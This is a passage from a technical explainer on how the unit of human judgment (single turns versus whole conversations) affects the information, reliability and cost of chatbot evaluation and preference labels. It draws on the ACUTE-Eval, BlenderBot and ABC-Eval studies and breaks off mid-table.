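where r_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, that one step can bring. For an episode of 24 steps and an r_max of 0.5, the factor is about 403 with one label for the whole episode, 4.5 with four labels, and 1.3 with a label on every step. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended the analysis to larger problems and proved that no algorithm can avoid the exponential factor in the worst case. Their lower bound otherwise grows only with the square root of m.

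In both papers, the number of segments hardly matters if the rater reports the noisy total of the rewards instead of a thumbs up or down. This fits the table, where the rater whose noise grows with the square root of length does about as well as the turn rater. Much of the loss on long segments therefore comes from reducing a large total to one of two answers.

A thumbs-up for a whole conversation carries little information once the assistant earns one nearly every time. Chat developers mostly collect comparisons, where this problem is milder because a comparison depends only on the gap between two systems, which can stay small while both improve. Judging every step of an episode takes more work, since a rater gives 24 answers instead of one for a 24-step episode.

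### What no number of labels will settle

More labels improve precision, but each unit of judgment leaves some questions unanswered no matter how many a developer collects. For example, turn comparisons cannot measure the quality of the conversation history, because both replies share it.

Suppose a reward model fitted to turn comparisons gives the Tbilisi plan a score of 2 when it follows the Savannah mistake and the woman's correction, and a score of 3 when it follows the question "country or state?" Adding 5 to the score of every reply that follows the mistake would not change the model's predictions for any turn comparison, but it would put the path through the mistake ahead, 7 to 3. Training on more turn labels would give no reason to prefer either version of the model.

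Comparisons between replies to the same history do not fix the level of the reward for that history. This does no harm as long as training treats each turn as a separate problem, because the assistant is choosing only among replies to a history it can't change. It does harm when developers add up scores from different turns or use them to rank finished conversations. Even a constant added to every reward, which comparisons between sequences of equal length cannot detect, can reverse the goal. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid in which each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its destination. If the learned reward is higher by 2 everywhere, each step has a reward of +1 and the best policy is never to arrive. Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned rewards to average zero because the comparisons did not fix the level.

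A turn rater who looks ahead helps with part of this. When she compares the Savannah plan with the clarifying question at turn 1, she compares the two futures that begin there. Her labels still don't put histories that divided earlier on a common scale. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, by Shani and colleagues, solves that problem by estimating a reply's value as how often the conversation that continues from it would, once finished, beat another conversation held from the beginning. A developer can then compare replies in quite different histories, but the labels have to be judgments of whole conversations.

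A dialogue label gives the overall level of a conversation but not the scores of its individual turns. Suppose a rater gives the Georgia conversation 3 out of 5, and the 3 is exactly the average of the scores she privately gave its six turns. Those scores must add up to 18. Of the 15,625 ways to give six turns whole-number scores from 1 to 5, 1,751 add up to 18, including six 3s and a sequence alternating between 5 and 1.

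The same holds for the comparison of A and B. A lead of 0.2 at every turn and a lead of 1.2 at turn 3 alone both total 1.2, so a rater who sums chooses A 77% of the time in either case, and no number of such choices would distinguish the two. Turn comparisons would, because in the second case raters favour A 77% of the time at turn 3 and split evenly at every other turn. The 6.40 units of information in the table are all about the total, and the dialogue comparison gives no information about how that total is divided among the turns.

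A label on a whole conversation doesn't show which turn decided it, so developers can isolate the effect of one turn only by labelling many conversations in which the same things happen in different combinations. Suppose recommending a train that does not exist lowers a reply's score by 1 point, enough that an otherwise identical reply without the train wins 73% of the time. Now put the two replies in conversations whose other five turns also differ in score, each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point, and suppose the rater judges by the total. The conversation without the train then wins about 64% of the time, and a developer needs roughly three times as many comparisons to be equally sure that the train did harm. If nonexistent trains appear mostly in cheerful conversations, more labels of the same kind may never separate the effect of the train from the effect of the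 cheerfulness.

### Six labels from one person

The figure of 1.49 units for six turn comparisons assumes the comparisons are independent, and in practice they seldom are. The same woman makes all six, about one trip and in one mood. Her rating of the apology at turn 5 depends a good deal on the train at turn 3. If she likes one system's breezy tone at the start, she will probably still like it at turn 4.

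Statisticians summarize this kind of dependence by the lag-one autocorrelation ρ, the correlation between each label and the one before it. If the dependence fades steadily with distance, n labels are worth about as much as

n_eff = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. Thirty labels with ρ = 0.5 count as 30 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 10. The formula is an approximation for long series and a little harsh on short ones. For six labels it gives 2, where the exact calculation gives about 2.6. The six turn comparisons would then carry about 0.63 units instead of 1.49. The same correlation would hurt a dialogue rater who misjudges each turn separately, because errors that lean the same way also pile up faster in her total.

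The information in a set of labels therefore depends on how they are spread across conversations as well as on how many there are. With ρ at 0.5, thirty labels carry about as much information as 10 independent ones if they all come from one long conversation, about 13 if they come from five conversations of six turns each, and 30 if each comes from a different conversation.

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) examines what happens when researchers ignore autocorrelation between turns. Schessl used 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four commercial chatbots, with 11,639 pairs of user and assistant messages. He computed 66 automatic measures for each pair and tested whether they were associated with labels of manipulative behaviour by the assistant. The autocorrelation of the measures ranged from 0.06, for how far the text's meaning moves between turns, to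 0.93, for running totals. At 0.93, the 11,639 pairs carry about as much information as 435 independent pairs.

When Schessl pooled all the turns as if they were independent, 81 associations between a measure and a label passed the usual test for significance. He then checked which ones stayed significant under each of two corrections, the formula above and a resampling method that draws whole conversations instead of single turns. Only 47 passed both, so 42% dropped out. In his survey of about 30 recent papers that report turn-level statistics, 26 made no correction.

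The 42% comes from five users and one set of measures, with labels made by a language model. The measures were also automatic, and the autocorrelation of human preferences may be quite different. An association that dropped out after correction may still be real. When Schessl repeated the analysis with a larger part of his data and checked it on 50 conversations he had set aside, 25 of the 44 associations that had survived correction appeared again, as did 9 of the 30 that had not. His formula is also strict. The usual formula for a correlation between two series uses the product of their autocorrelations, while his uses only that of the measure. If the autocorrelation is 0.8 for the measure and 0.5 for the labels, 200 turns count as about 86 by the usual formula and 22 by his. Still, it is hard to dispute that treating turns as independent overstates significance, and anyone who tests a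 chatbot on live turn labels can avoid this error by computing significance with the conversation as the unit.

### How long a stretch to judge

Taking every label from a different conversation avoids the dependence between labels, but the rater then has to work out what is going on in each conversation before judging anything in it. Christiano and colleagues found a similar problem with video clips. Raters needed a while just to understand very short clips, so shortening them further saved no time. Beyond a certain length, rating time grew in proportion to clip length. Longer clips helped training significantly more per clip but significantly less per frame.

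Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time was still proportional to length. Presumably, lengthening a clip below that point adds information without taking the rater longer, while above it each extra second takes as much time as the one before and adds less information. Their clips lasted one to two seconds, and raters took three to five seconds on average to answer. Single frames were only slightly quicker to compare, and matching the results with them would have taken many more comparisons. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs of a task. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human time.

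Outside readers have to do most of the work of understanding a conversation before rating part of it. To judge turn 6 of the Georgia conversation, a reader first has to read turns 1 to 5, which the woman planning the trip has already read. Rating very short stretches therefore suits participants better than readers, although measuring the minutes spent per label is the only way to know by how much.

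Knox and colleagues identify another drawback of the shortest stretches. Reinforcement learning usually applies a discount factor, a number that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. When each label covers a single step, there is no later reward to discount, so the labels are the same whatever the factor. They point out that the best-known language models trained on human preferences, including InstructGPT and ChatGPT, learned from labels of this kind. The developer then has to assume how much a later turn should count.

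Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, put the two sides of the trade-off into one formula. Their rater judges a stretch of L steps by the rewards it contains plus her own forecast of what will follow, and the forecast may be wrong by up to ν. Each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, γ is the discount factor, and N is the number of steps she reads in a round of training. With 95% probability, the error in the estimated quality of the agent is at most

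1/(1 − γ) × √(L × ln 40 / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

The first term grows with L because a rater who reads a fixed amount of text can rate fewer long stretches than short ones. The second term shrinks because a longer stretch leaves her less to forecast. At L = 1, she rates a single turn and forecasts the rest of the conversation, so all of her forecasting error enters the result. The table shows the bound for γ = 0.9, which makes the highest possible quality 10, and for ν = 5, which represents a poor forecaster.

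| Length of stretch (L) | Bound after reading 1,000 steps | Bound after reading 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 21 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 34 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 1.9 |

The best length is about 21 steps with the smaller budget and about 34 with the larger. When raters judge single steps, ten times as much reading hardly helps, because more labels do not make the rater a better forecaster. If the rater forecasts perfectly (ν = 0), only the first term remains and single steps are best.

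Assmus and colleagues also found that the best stretch length rose with the labelling budget when they trained a simulated running robot with six budgets and stretches of 5 to 40 steps. A program, rather than people, derived the preferences from the task's true reward and answered each query 50 times so that the algorithm could estimate the strength of each preference. The formula also treats the strength as known and leaves out the flat part of the logistic curve. That flat part is another reason for keeping stretches short when each pair gets a single answer.

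They also tried the idea on text, training the language model GPT-J to continue prompts without toxic language. One method compared single sentences, and two others compared whole continuations. An automatic toxicity detector judged about the same amount of text in each case. When the continuations grew from 64 to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), training on sentences reduced toxicity faster, while training on whole continuations reduced it more slowly. Toxicity is a favourable case for short stretches, because an insult is usually visible in the sentence that contains it, and the experiment included nothing like the clarifying question.

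## Trials that compare rating methods on the same chatbots

Any formula for the value of a label assumes something about how people judge conversations. Researchers can check these assumptions by rating the same chatbots with several methods and measuring each method's sensitivity, which is how readily it detects a real difference between two systems for a given amount of labour. Facebook AI Research ran two trials of this kind, in 2019 and 2022, and Stephen Roller and Jason Weston worked on both.

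### Comparing finished conversations

In 2019, most chatbot tests either showed people a recorded conversation and had them compare possible next replies, which was quick and cheap, or had people chat with a bot and then rate it, which took longer. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) combined the two methods by having readers compare finished conversations.

Readers saw the bots' messages in colour and the people's in grey, because they were meant to judge only the bots. Each reader answered one question by picking a bot, ideally with a short written reason. The team let each reader make only a few comparisons to limit any one person's influence. Each reader's first task was a check with a known answer, comparing a conversation between two people with one involving a weak bot. The team threw out the work of anyone who preferred the bot on this task or never gave a reason.

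The team also tested 13 wordings of the question on a hand-picked pair of conversations for each task, with about 20 answers per wording. For engagingness, 87.5% of raters agreed when asked "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" and 82.5% agreed when asked "Which speaker is more engaging to talk to?" For interestingness, agreement ranged from 86.7% for the best wording to 69.6% for "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" With so few answers, even that 17-point gap is only three or four people and could be chance. Each pair also matched a human against a poor bot, which is an easy comparison, so the test is weak evidence about which wording works best for two bots of similar quality.

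Li and colleagues tested comparisons on chatbots that earlier papers had already evaluated with dialogue ratings. On Wizard of Wikipedia, a task in which a well-informed speaker discusses a topic with a curious one, the comparisons found a statistically significant difference in 8 of the 10 pairings and the ratings in 6. Results were mixed on PersonaChat, where two strangers with invented traits get to know each other. Of the nine pairings with published ratings for how engaging the bots were, the ratings found a significant difference in five, and comparisons of the bots' chats with people found one in only three. Comparisons of self-chats, in which each bot talks to itself, found a significant difference in all nine.

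Comparing self-chats is cheap, but it can clearly favor the wrong bot. One bot, built by Hugging Face, ranked differently in self-chats than in human chats. It came fourth of seven when it talked to people, but its conversations with itself quickly deteriorated. Against a simple baseline that picked its replies from a stored set, it won 55% of comparisons of human chats but only 26% of comparisons of self-chats.

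The team took one fairly close pair of PersonaChat bots and estimated each method's chance of finding a significant difference for a given number of person-hours. Dialogue ratings never reached significance, while both kinds of comparison did, and comparisons of self-chats needed the fewest hours. One explanation is that comparisons are more sensitive. But published ratings of how human the same two bots sounded were about a hundredth of a point apart, while raters comparing conversations chose one of them as more human 64% of the time. The two methods may have measured somewhat different things, since the ratings came from people who had held the conversations and the comparisons from people who read them.

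This trial tested ratings against comparisons, and people judged whole conversations in both. A test of the unit of judgment came three years later.

### Five methods on four chatbots

Smith and colleagues used four versions of BlenderBot, a chatbot that Roller, Dinan and colleagues built for small talk (*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, 2020).

- BlenderBot3B has 2.7 billion parameters. Its developers pretrained it on Reddit discussions, then fine-tuned it on conversations in which crowdworkers showed personality, knowledge and empathy. Its replies must be at least 20 tokens long.
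- BlenderBot3B-M0 is the same model without the minimum length.
- BlenderBot90M has the same fine-tuning but only 90 million parameters.
- Reddit3B has the size of BlenderBot3B but no fine-tuning.

The trial paired BlenderBot3B with each of the other bots, so that the two in a pair differed in reply length, size or fine-tuning. Crowdworkers played a character described in two sentences and opened each six-turn chat with "Hi!" The raters answered questions about preference, humanness and interestingness. The wording of the comparison questions came from ACUTE-Eval.

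| Method | Who judges | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Turn rating | The person chatting | Marks each reply as engaging, human-like or interesting, or not |
| Dialogue rating | The same person, in the same chat | Scores the bot from 1 to 5 on each question at the end |
| Turn comparison | The person chatting | Picks one of two bots' replies at every turn and writes a reason |
| Dialogue comparison, human chats | A reader | Picks one of two finished conversations |
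| Dialogue comparison, self-chats | A reader | Does the same with conversations each bot held with itself |

Turn comparisons took an average of 5.73 worker-hours for each pair of bots on each question, and dialogue comparisons took 6.03. Joint turn and dialogue ratings took 4.39 hours per bot, and each rated chat answered all three questions at once. Covering three pairs on three questions therefore took about 52 hours with turn comparisons or 54 with dialogue comparisons, while rating all four bots took about 18.

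Dividing hours by labels gives about nine minutes for a chat with six turn comparisons, about four for a chat with joint ratings, and just over one for a dialogue comparison. Writing a reason after every choice probably accounts for much of the gap between the two kinds of chat.

### What each method picked up

The table gives BlenderBot3B's win rate on the preference question, the share of judgments in its favour. Smith and colleagues expected it to be the better bot in every pair, so they took a higher win rate to mean a more sensitive method.

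| BlenderBot3B differs in | Turn comparison | Dialogue comparison, human chats | Dialogue comparison, self-chats | Turn rating | Dialogue rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Size | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Fine-tuning | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

Raters who scored one bot at a time did not choose between bots, so the researchers calculated a win rate by repeatedly drawing ratings of both bots at random and counting how often BlenderBot3B scored higher.

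For length, both kinds of comparison did far better than ratings. Someone rating a single bot has nothing to compare its replies with, but the difference is easy to see when a short reply appears beside a long one, and easier still when whole conversations appear side by side. The written reasons are consistent with this explanation. People who chose the longer replies used words such as "information" and "detailed", and those who chose the shorter ones wrote "simple", "short" and "direct".

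Turn comparisons were far ahead for fine-tuning. The gap was wider still on humanness, where turn comparisons gave 93% and dialogue comparisons of human chats gave 54%. Reddit3B often gave replies that made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that this is obvious to someone waiting for an answer to their own message, but easier to overlook in a stranger's conversation. Participants who rated Reddit3B on its own may also have noticed the nonsensical replies, but they had no sensible ones to compare them with.

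The fine-tuning result may not be due to the unit of judgment. Only the people comparing turns took part in the conversation, which may explain part of the lead of 93% over 70%. No group in the trial compared single replies as readers, or held two conversations and then compared them.

All the methods showed small differences between models of different sizes. Dialogue ratings showed the largest, at 60% on preference, 66% on humanness and 64% on interestingness. Smith and colleagues think slight differences may show more clearly over a whole conversation, but they can't be sure how big the true difference is. In 2020, Roller and colleagues compared self-chats of a large and a small BlenderBot, and the larger won 57% to 43%, which was not significant. In comparisons of chats with humans against Meena, a chatbot from Google, the larger model won 75% and the smaller one 61%, which is some reason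 to believe that size helped.

Those earlier tests also show that self-chat comparisons give similar results when repeated. Chatbots with a 20-token minimum reply length won 83% of comparisons in 2020 and 82% in 2022, and larger models won 57% and then 55%.

The win rates show roughly how raters combine turns. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a whole-conversation lead would be 2.4 to 6 times a one-turn lead if raters added up six turns, depending on the noise, and equal to it if they averaged them. The ratio of the lead in human-chat dialogue comparisons to the lead in single choices at turns 2 to 6 was about 1.7 for length and 0.6 for fine-tuning. Raters in this trial were far from adding up six turns, although the difference between readers and participants makes this comparison less clear too.

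### Leaving out the greeting and counting by conversation

Smith and colleagues calculated the turn comparison column in the table by dropping the bot's first reply and then counting each conversation as a win for whichever bot won more of the remaining five turns, a rule known as winner-takes-all. The next table shows how each step affected the preference win rates.

| BlenderBot3B differs in | All six turns | Turns 2 to 6 | Turns 2 to 6, winner-takes-all |
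|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 63% | 67% | 74% |
| Size | 48% | 52% | 49% |
| Fine-tuning | 80% | 82% | 93% |

On the preference question, BlenderBot3B won only 26% of first turns against BlenderBot90M, then 56% of second turns. The first turn differed because it answers "Hi!" The smaller bot began with "Hi" or "Hello" much more often, and people seem to like having a greeting returned. First replies are mostly pleasantries and perhaps reveal little about a bot. Still, the researchers decided what to leave out after seeing which turns hurt the bot they expected to win. Liking a returned greeting is a real preference, and a better win rate is not enough reason to exclude it.

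Counting by conversation widens a clear lead, because a bot that wins most turns wins the majority in an even larger share of conversations. If each of five choices in a conversation independently favoured one bot 82% of the time, that bot would win 96% of conversations, and at 67% it would win 80%. The trial's figures were 93% and 74%. A tendency for choices in the same conversation to favour the same bot could explain the lower figures, but with only about 40 conversations per pair, the difference may be due to chance.

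A higher win rate obtained this way also varies more. Smith and colleagues split each set of labels into 45-minute blocks of work and measured how much the win rate changed between blocks. For turn comparisons, the standard deviation was 8 to 11 percentage points when they counted every choice and 13 to 24 when they counted by conversation. Self-chat comparisons varied least, at 6 to 9 points, and dialogue ratings varied by 14 to 16. Ratings also depended so heavily on the day that the team had to collect them for all four bots at once.

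### The labour needed for a clear result

Smith and colleagues also estimated how many worker-hours each method needs to show a statistically significant difference, including the time workers spend qualifying for the task. For turn comparisons they went back to counting every choice, because winner-takes-all reduces five labels to one and so requires more conversations. They report that the hours roughly followed the win rates.

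A short calculation shows how steep that relation is. With n labels, the win rate of two equal bots has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, and a result is significant at the usual 5% level when it lies 1.96 standard errors from one half. An observed win rate p is therefore just significant at about

n = 0.96 / (p − 0.5)²

| BlenderBot3B differs in | Turn comparisons needed (turns 2 to 6) | Dialogue comparisons needed (human chats) |
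|---|---|---|
| Length | 33 | 13 |
| Size | 2,400 | 270 |
| Fine-tuning | 9 | 24 |

Testing length and fine-tuning takes little work with either method. For size, the turn comparisons would take about 70 hours at the trial's pace of five usable choices from a nine-minute chat. The dialogue comparisons would take about five hours, plus the time people spend holding the chats. The figure of 2,400 turn comparisons is very uncertain, because it would be 600 if the true rate were 54% and 9,600 if it were 51%. It also assumes that choices from the same conversation are independent, which makes turn comparisons look more efficient than they are.

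Smith and colleagues suggest comparing single turns when two bots are expected to differ in how sensibly they answer, and whole conversations when the expected differences are subtle or involve patterns such as average length. They add that three pairs of bots are too few to support such a broad rule.

### Later turns count for more

Because the same people rated both the individual turns and the whole dialogue, the researchers could examine which turns most influenced the final score. They averaged each person's answers over the three questions and fitted a linear regression to predict the final score from the ratings of the six replies. Ratings of later replies generally had larger coefficients. Smith and colleagues interpret this as a sign of recency bias, in which people remember the latest turns best. Psychologists have found that this bias is stronger when people judge immediately,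 as these raters did.

The late marks may also predict the final score without causing it. By the sixth reply, a person has largely made up her mind about the bot and may mark that reply according to her opinion of the whole chat. Either way, a dialogue rating collected like this is a poor substitute for the average of the turn ratings. If the woman in the Georgia conversation judged as these raters did, the flawless itinerary at turn 6 would outweigh the Savannah plan at turn 1 in her overall rating.

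### Mixing the two kinds of label

Because each method did well on a different pair, the researchers combined them. They drew one turn comparison for every five self-chat comparisons and calculated the win rate of the mixture.

| BlenderBot3B differs in | Turn comparisons, turns 2 to 6 | Self-chat comparisons | Mixture, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 67% | 82% | 80% |
| Size | 52% | 55% | 54% |
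| Fine-tuning | 82% | 66% | 69% |

A mixture of this kind is a weighted average, so its win rate must fall between those of its parts. A team that doesn't know in advance how two bots differ can use it to avoid relying entirely on the worse method, but it never matches the better one. For fine-tuning, its win rate was only 3 points higher than that of self-chats alone. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture doesn't always beat the separate methods.

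An average of the turn and dialogue ratings from the same chat, with the dialogue rating weighted five or ten times as heavily, reached significance somewhat sooner than the dialogue rating alone and far sooner than the turn ratings alone. Combining the ratings takes no extra labour, because the same person gives both in one sitting. Other designs that collect both labels, such as *InterMT*, are meant for training as well as testing.

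### What the trials cannot show

Both trials measured how well a method tells two systems apart, and a method can do this well while producing poor training data. Raters comparing self-chats detected the difference in reply length very reliably. This helps a researcher who wants to know whether two bots differ, but a reward model trained on the same labels could learn that longer is better. Roller and colleagues tested minimum reply lengths against no minimum and found that 40 tokens did no better than 20 (82% and 83%), so raters' preference for longer replies levels off. A reward model trained only on pairs of short and medium replies would not learn where that happens.

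The conversations were also short and aimless. Nobody needed an answer, so clarifying questions had little use and facts seldom mattered. Roller and colleagues found it easy to get their bots to make factual errors, but these errors were rare in crowdworkers' chats, which tended to stay on shallow topics. BlenderBot could process only the last 128 tokens of a conversation. With replies of about 21 tokens and user messages of about 16, it lost access to the opening after three or four exchanges. Today's assistants can process far more than six exchanges at once, so they make fewer mistakes caused by losing earlier parts of a conversation.

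Whole conversations of this length can also hide a bot's habits. In 100 chats, the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot used the phrase "Do you have" 110 times, compared with 6 times in the same number of human utterances. Roller and colleagues trained a version that used it 60 times, but it did no better in comparisons of how engaging the bots were. They attribute this to the evaluation, in which raters judged short chats separately. They also collected 100 conversations of 28 turns, counting both speakers' messages, which was twice the usual length. Scores for the second halves did not differ significantly from those for the shorter chats. The team concluded that either the conversations must be longer still or raters must judge them whole, which is a heavy task for someone who did not take part in them.

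Smith and colleagues did not report how often their raters agreed with one another. Finch and colleagues measured agreement among raters in a separate comparison of methods. *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation* (2024) still sorts human evaluation by whether raters judge a turn or a whole dialogue and whether they judge one bot or two, the choices that Smith and colleagues tested in every combination.

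Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 trial with human raters on assistants from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work is *UXBench Pro* (2026), which scores assistants such as Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max both by turn and by whole conversation, using a simulated user. Turn scores separated every pair of assistants, and whole-conversation scores separated 95.2% of them, which would be 20 of the 21 pairs among seven assistants. Qwen3.7-Max came first on both. How often an assistant solved the user's problem was almost unrelated to how often the simulated user gave up. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked in the middle on solving problems and had the highest rate of abandoned conversations, 4.7%. The simulator's rule for when to leave may partly explain that rate, so it is weak evidence about how real users would behave.

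## Rater agreement and rating time

Careful raters can label the same conversation differently. Developers can average out much of this disagreement by hiring more raters, but each one adds rating time. The study that introduced ABC-Eval, the set of yes-or-no labels for behaviours in each reply, measured both agreement and time for several units of judgment. Sarah Finch, James Finch and Jinho Choi of Emory University first posted the study in 2022.

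### Forty labels on 400 conversations

Undergraduates held 400 conversations, 100 with each of four chatbots. Each conversation had about 30 messages, about 15 of them from the bot, compared with six bot messages in the 2022 Facebook trial. In each session, a student talked to two bots, rated each from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and then said which bot was better on each quality.

The Emory team then hired readers who had taken no part in the conversations. They worked for the annotation company Surge HQ at about $20 an hour and labelled the transcripts in four ways.

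| Method | What the reader judges | Question | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue rating | One whole conversation | Eight broad qualities, such as relevance and overall quality, from 1 to 5 | 8 |
| Dialogue comparison | Two whole conversations | The same eight qualities, choosing the better bot | 8 per pair |
| Turn rating | Each reply in a conversation | The same eight qualities, from 1 to 5 | About 120 |
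| Behaviour labels (ABC-Eval) | Each reply in a conversation | 16 narrow behaviours, yes or no | About 240 |

That makes 40 kinds of label. A second reader labelled a random 100 of the conversations so that the team could measure agreement.

The table has no turn comparisons because they need two replies to the same history, which finished conversations with different bots do not provide. The team could have shown students two candidate replies at every turn, as Smith and colleagues did, but each transcript would then have mixed the replies of two bots. A label such as self-contradiction would no longer make sense, because a bot could contradict something the other bot had said. A developer can also generate an alternative reply to a recorded history, but the reader then judges a reply that the user never saw.

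### Agreement beyond chance

The share of cases in which two raters agree is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each flag 5% of replies for some fault, at random. They will agree on 90.5% of replies without having read any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agree on 95% of replies, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The Emory team used Krippendorff's alpha, which follows the same principle but can also treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

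Readers agreed more on most of the behaviour labels than on most of the ratings and comparisons. Agreement was about the same for ratings and comparisons, except on overall quality, where readers agreed more about which conversation was better than about how good each one was. The follow-up, *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023), reports alpha for the Surge HQ readers. For overall quality, alpha was 0.29 for dialogue ratings and 0.47 for dialogue comparisons. Averaged over all eight qualities, it was 0.28 for ratings and 0.30 for comparisons.

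An alpha of 0.29 is low, but a developer can raise reliability by averaging several raters. According to the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k × α / (1 + (k − 1) × α)

A developer would need about six dialogue ratings per conversation or three comparisons per pair to reach 0.7. The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, and it is only approximate for two-way choices.

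Disagreement between raters isn't always a sign of error. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, reused the 108 doubly labelled conversations, which contain 1,634 bot replies. Nobody had settled the cases where the two readers differed, so the data have two sets of human labels and no final set. They point out that the behaviours are not purely objective. For example, whether a reply shows a "lack of empathy" depends partly on the reader.

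### Vague questions and large units

Raters can disagree because the question is vague or because the unit is large. A reader who rates the assistant's consistency in the Georgia conversation must decide whether the withdrawn train counts against it, and by how much. The question would still be vague if the conversation had only two turns. In a longer conversation, the reader also has to remember several replies and combine them into one rating, and two readers may remember or weigh them differently.

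In ABC-Eval, raters assigning behaviour labels answer a narrower question about a smaller unit than raters scoring whole dialogues. They agree more, but we can't tell which of the two differences helped.

| | Whole conversation | Each reply |
|---|---|---|
| Broad question | Dialogue ratings and comparisons | Turn ratings |
| Narrow yes-or-no question | No method in the study | Behaviour labels |

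Turn ratings help a little in separating the effect of small units from that of narrow questions, because they ask the broad questions about single replies. The Emory team described ratings and comparisons as similarly reliable and did not single out turn ratings as better than dialogue ratings. This suggests that narrow questions did more for agreement than small units did. But the behaviour labels also had the advantage of offering only two answers. The team had refined them over several rounds of piloting too, whereas it took the definitions of the eight qualities word for word from an earlier paper.

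In the pilots, agreement changed a lot while the unit of judgment stayed the same. Annotators in the first pilot looked for four to nine behaviours in each pass through a conversation, and alpha was 0.18. They told the team that this was too much to keep track of. In the second pilot, they looked for only one to four behaviours per pass, and alpha rose to 0.49. The second group also had more graduate students, but alpha among graduate students alone still rose from 0.39 to 0.50. The team then wrote three practice conversations for each label, with correct answers and explanations. A third pilot, with four undergraduates, was too small to show whether the practice helped.

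The form of the question also mattered in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), which had people judge single replies throughout. In pilot studies, annotators struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. The researchers concluded that people treat reasonableness as something a reply either has or lacks, and that forcing a comparison adds noise and lowers agreement. They switched to a yes-or-no question, but every model except a random-reply baseline then scored above 80%, so the scores did little to distinguish the models.

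The empty cell in the table would hold a question such as "Did the bot contradict itself at any point?" If each reply independently had a 5% chance of containing a contradiction, about 54% of conversations with 15 replies would contain at least one. The answers would split almost evenly, so the question would be usable. Without such a question, the study can't separate the effect of the unit of judgment from the effect of the wording.

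### Minutes per conversation and per label

The Emory team recorded the median time each method took. The minutes per label follow from dividing by the number of labels.

| Method | Median minutes | Labels | Minutes per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue ratings | 2.8 per conversation | 8 | 0.35 |
| Dialogue comparisons | 4.4 per pair | 8 | 0.54 |
| Turn ratings | 19.9 per conversation | About 120 | 0.17 |
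| Behaviour labels, all 16 | 25.6 per conversation | About 240 | 0.11 |
| Behaviour labels, final set | 15.2 per conversation | About 135 | 0.11 |

The team lists 4.4 minutes as the time for one dialogue, but its cost estimate of about $290 is correct only if 4.4 minutes is the time for a pair (200 pairs at $20 an hour). The final set contains the behaviours the team kept after its analysis. The count of 135 labels is based on the assumption that these are the nine behaviours Finch and colleagues list as the most informative.

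Turn ratings take seven times as long as dialogue ratings per conversation, but half as long per label. Neither ratio isolates the effect of the unit of judgment, because the raters worked differently. A dialogue rater read the conversation once and answered eight questions. The times for turn ratings and behaviour labels are totals over several passes, and a turn rater went through the whole conversation once for each quality. Over eight passes, the 19.9 minutes for turn ratings come to about 2.5 minutes per pass, slightly less than the 2.8 minutes for dialogue ratings.

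A developer who wants only one quality can therefore get 15 turn ratings in about the time it takes to read the conversation and rate it once, because reading takes most of the time and marking each reply seems to add little. Turn ratings become slow when a developer wants many qualities and has raters reread the text for each. Asking about several qualities in one pass would save time, but the pilots suggest raters agree less when they must track many labels.

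The students took a median of about eight minutes to hold a conversation. Including that time, dialogue ratings took about 11 minutes per conversation and turn ratings about 28, which lowers the ratio of turn-rating to dialogue-rating time from seven to about two and a half. Developers who use existing logs don't need to spend the eight minutes.

*F-Actor* (2026), a paper on models for spoken conversation, gives a more recent timing. Twelve computer science researchers each rated 60 dialogues for coherence and for faithfulness to a given story. They took 56.1 minutes on average, or just under a minute per dialogue and about half a minute per label. The time per label is close to the Emory figure for dialogue ratings, but these raters judged different material on only two criteria.

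### Predicting the participant's verdict

Two readers can agree perfectly on something that no user cares about, so the Emory team checked how well each reader's label predicted the overall quality that the participating student had reported. The team measured that quality by the student's rating of each conversation and by the student's choice between two conversations, leaving out pairs that the student could not tell apart.

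Behaviour labels generally predicted quality better than the corresponding ratings did, and comparisons predicted it worst. The most predictive labels concerned emotional understanding, relevance, consistency and violations of common sense. Behaviour labels also explained the most about quality when the team combined all the labels from each method. Most of the behaviour labels strongly related to quality contributed something that the others did not, and the team found turn ratings similarly distinct. The eight dialogue ratings overlapped heavily, possibly because someone who has just finished a conversation answers all eight questions from a single general impression.

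The label for incorrect facts predicted quality poorly, although it separated all six pairs of bots. The quality ratings came from students in the middle of casual chats, who may not have noticed or minded false statements. The woman in the Georgia conversation gave full marks to the nonexistent train for much the same reason. A method gets no credit in this test for catching false facts, so the results show what participants like but are a poor guide to accuracy.

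### Telling the bots apart

The team also counted how many of the six pairings each label could separate at the 5% significance level, using 32 conversations per bot (or 32 pairs per pairing for comparisons). Below are each method's total count and its total time, calculated by multiplying the median times by the number of conversations.

| Method | Significant differences found | Reader hours |
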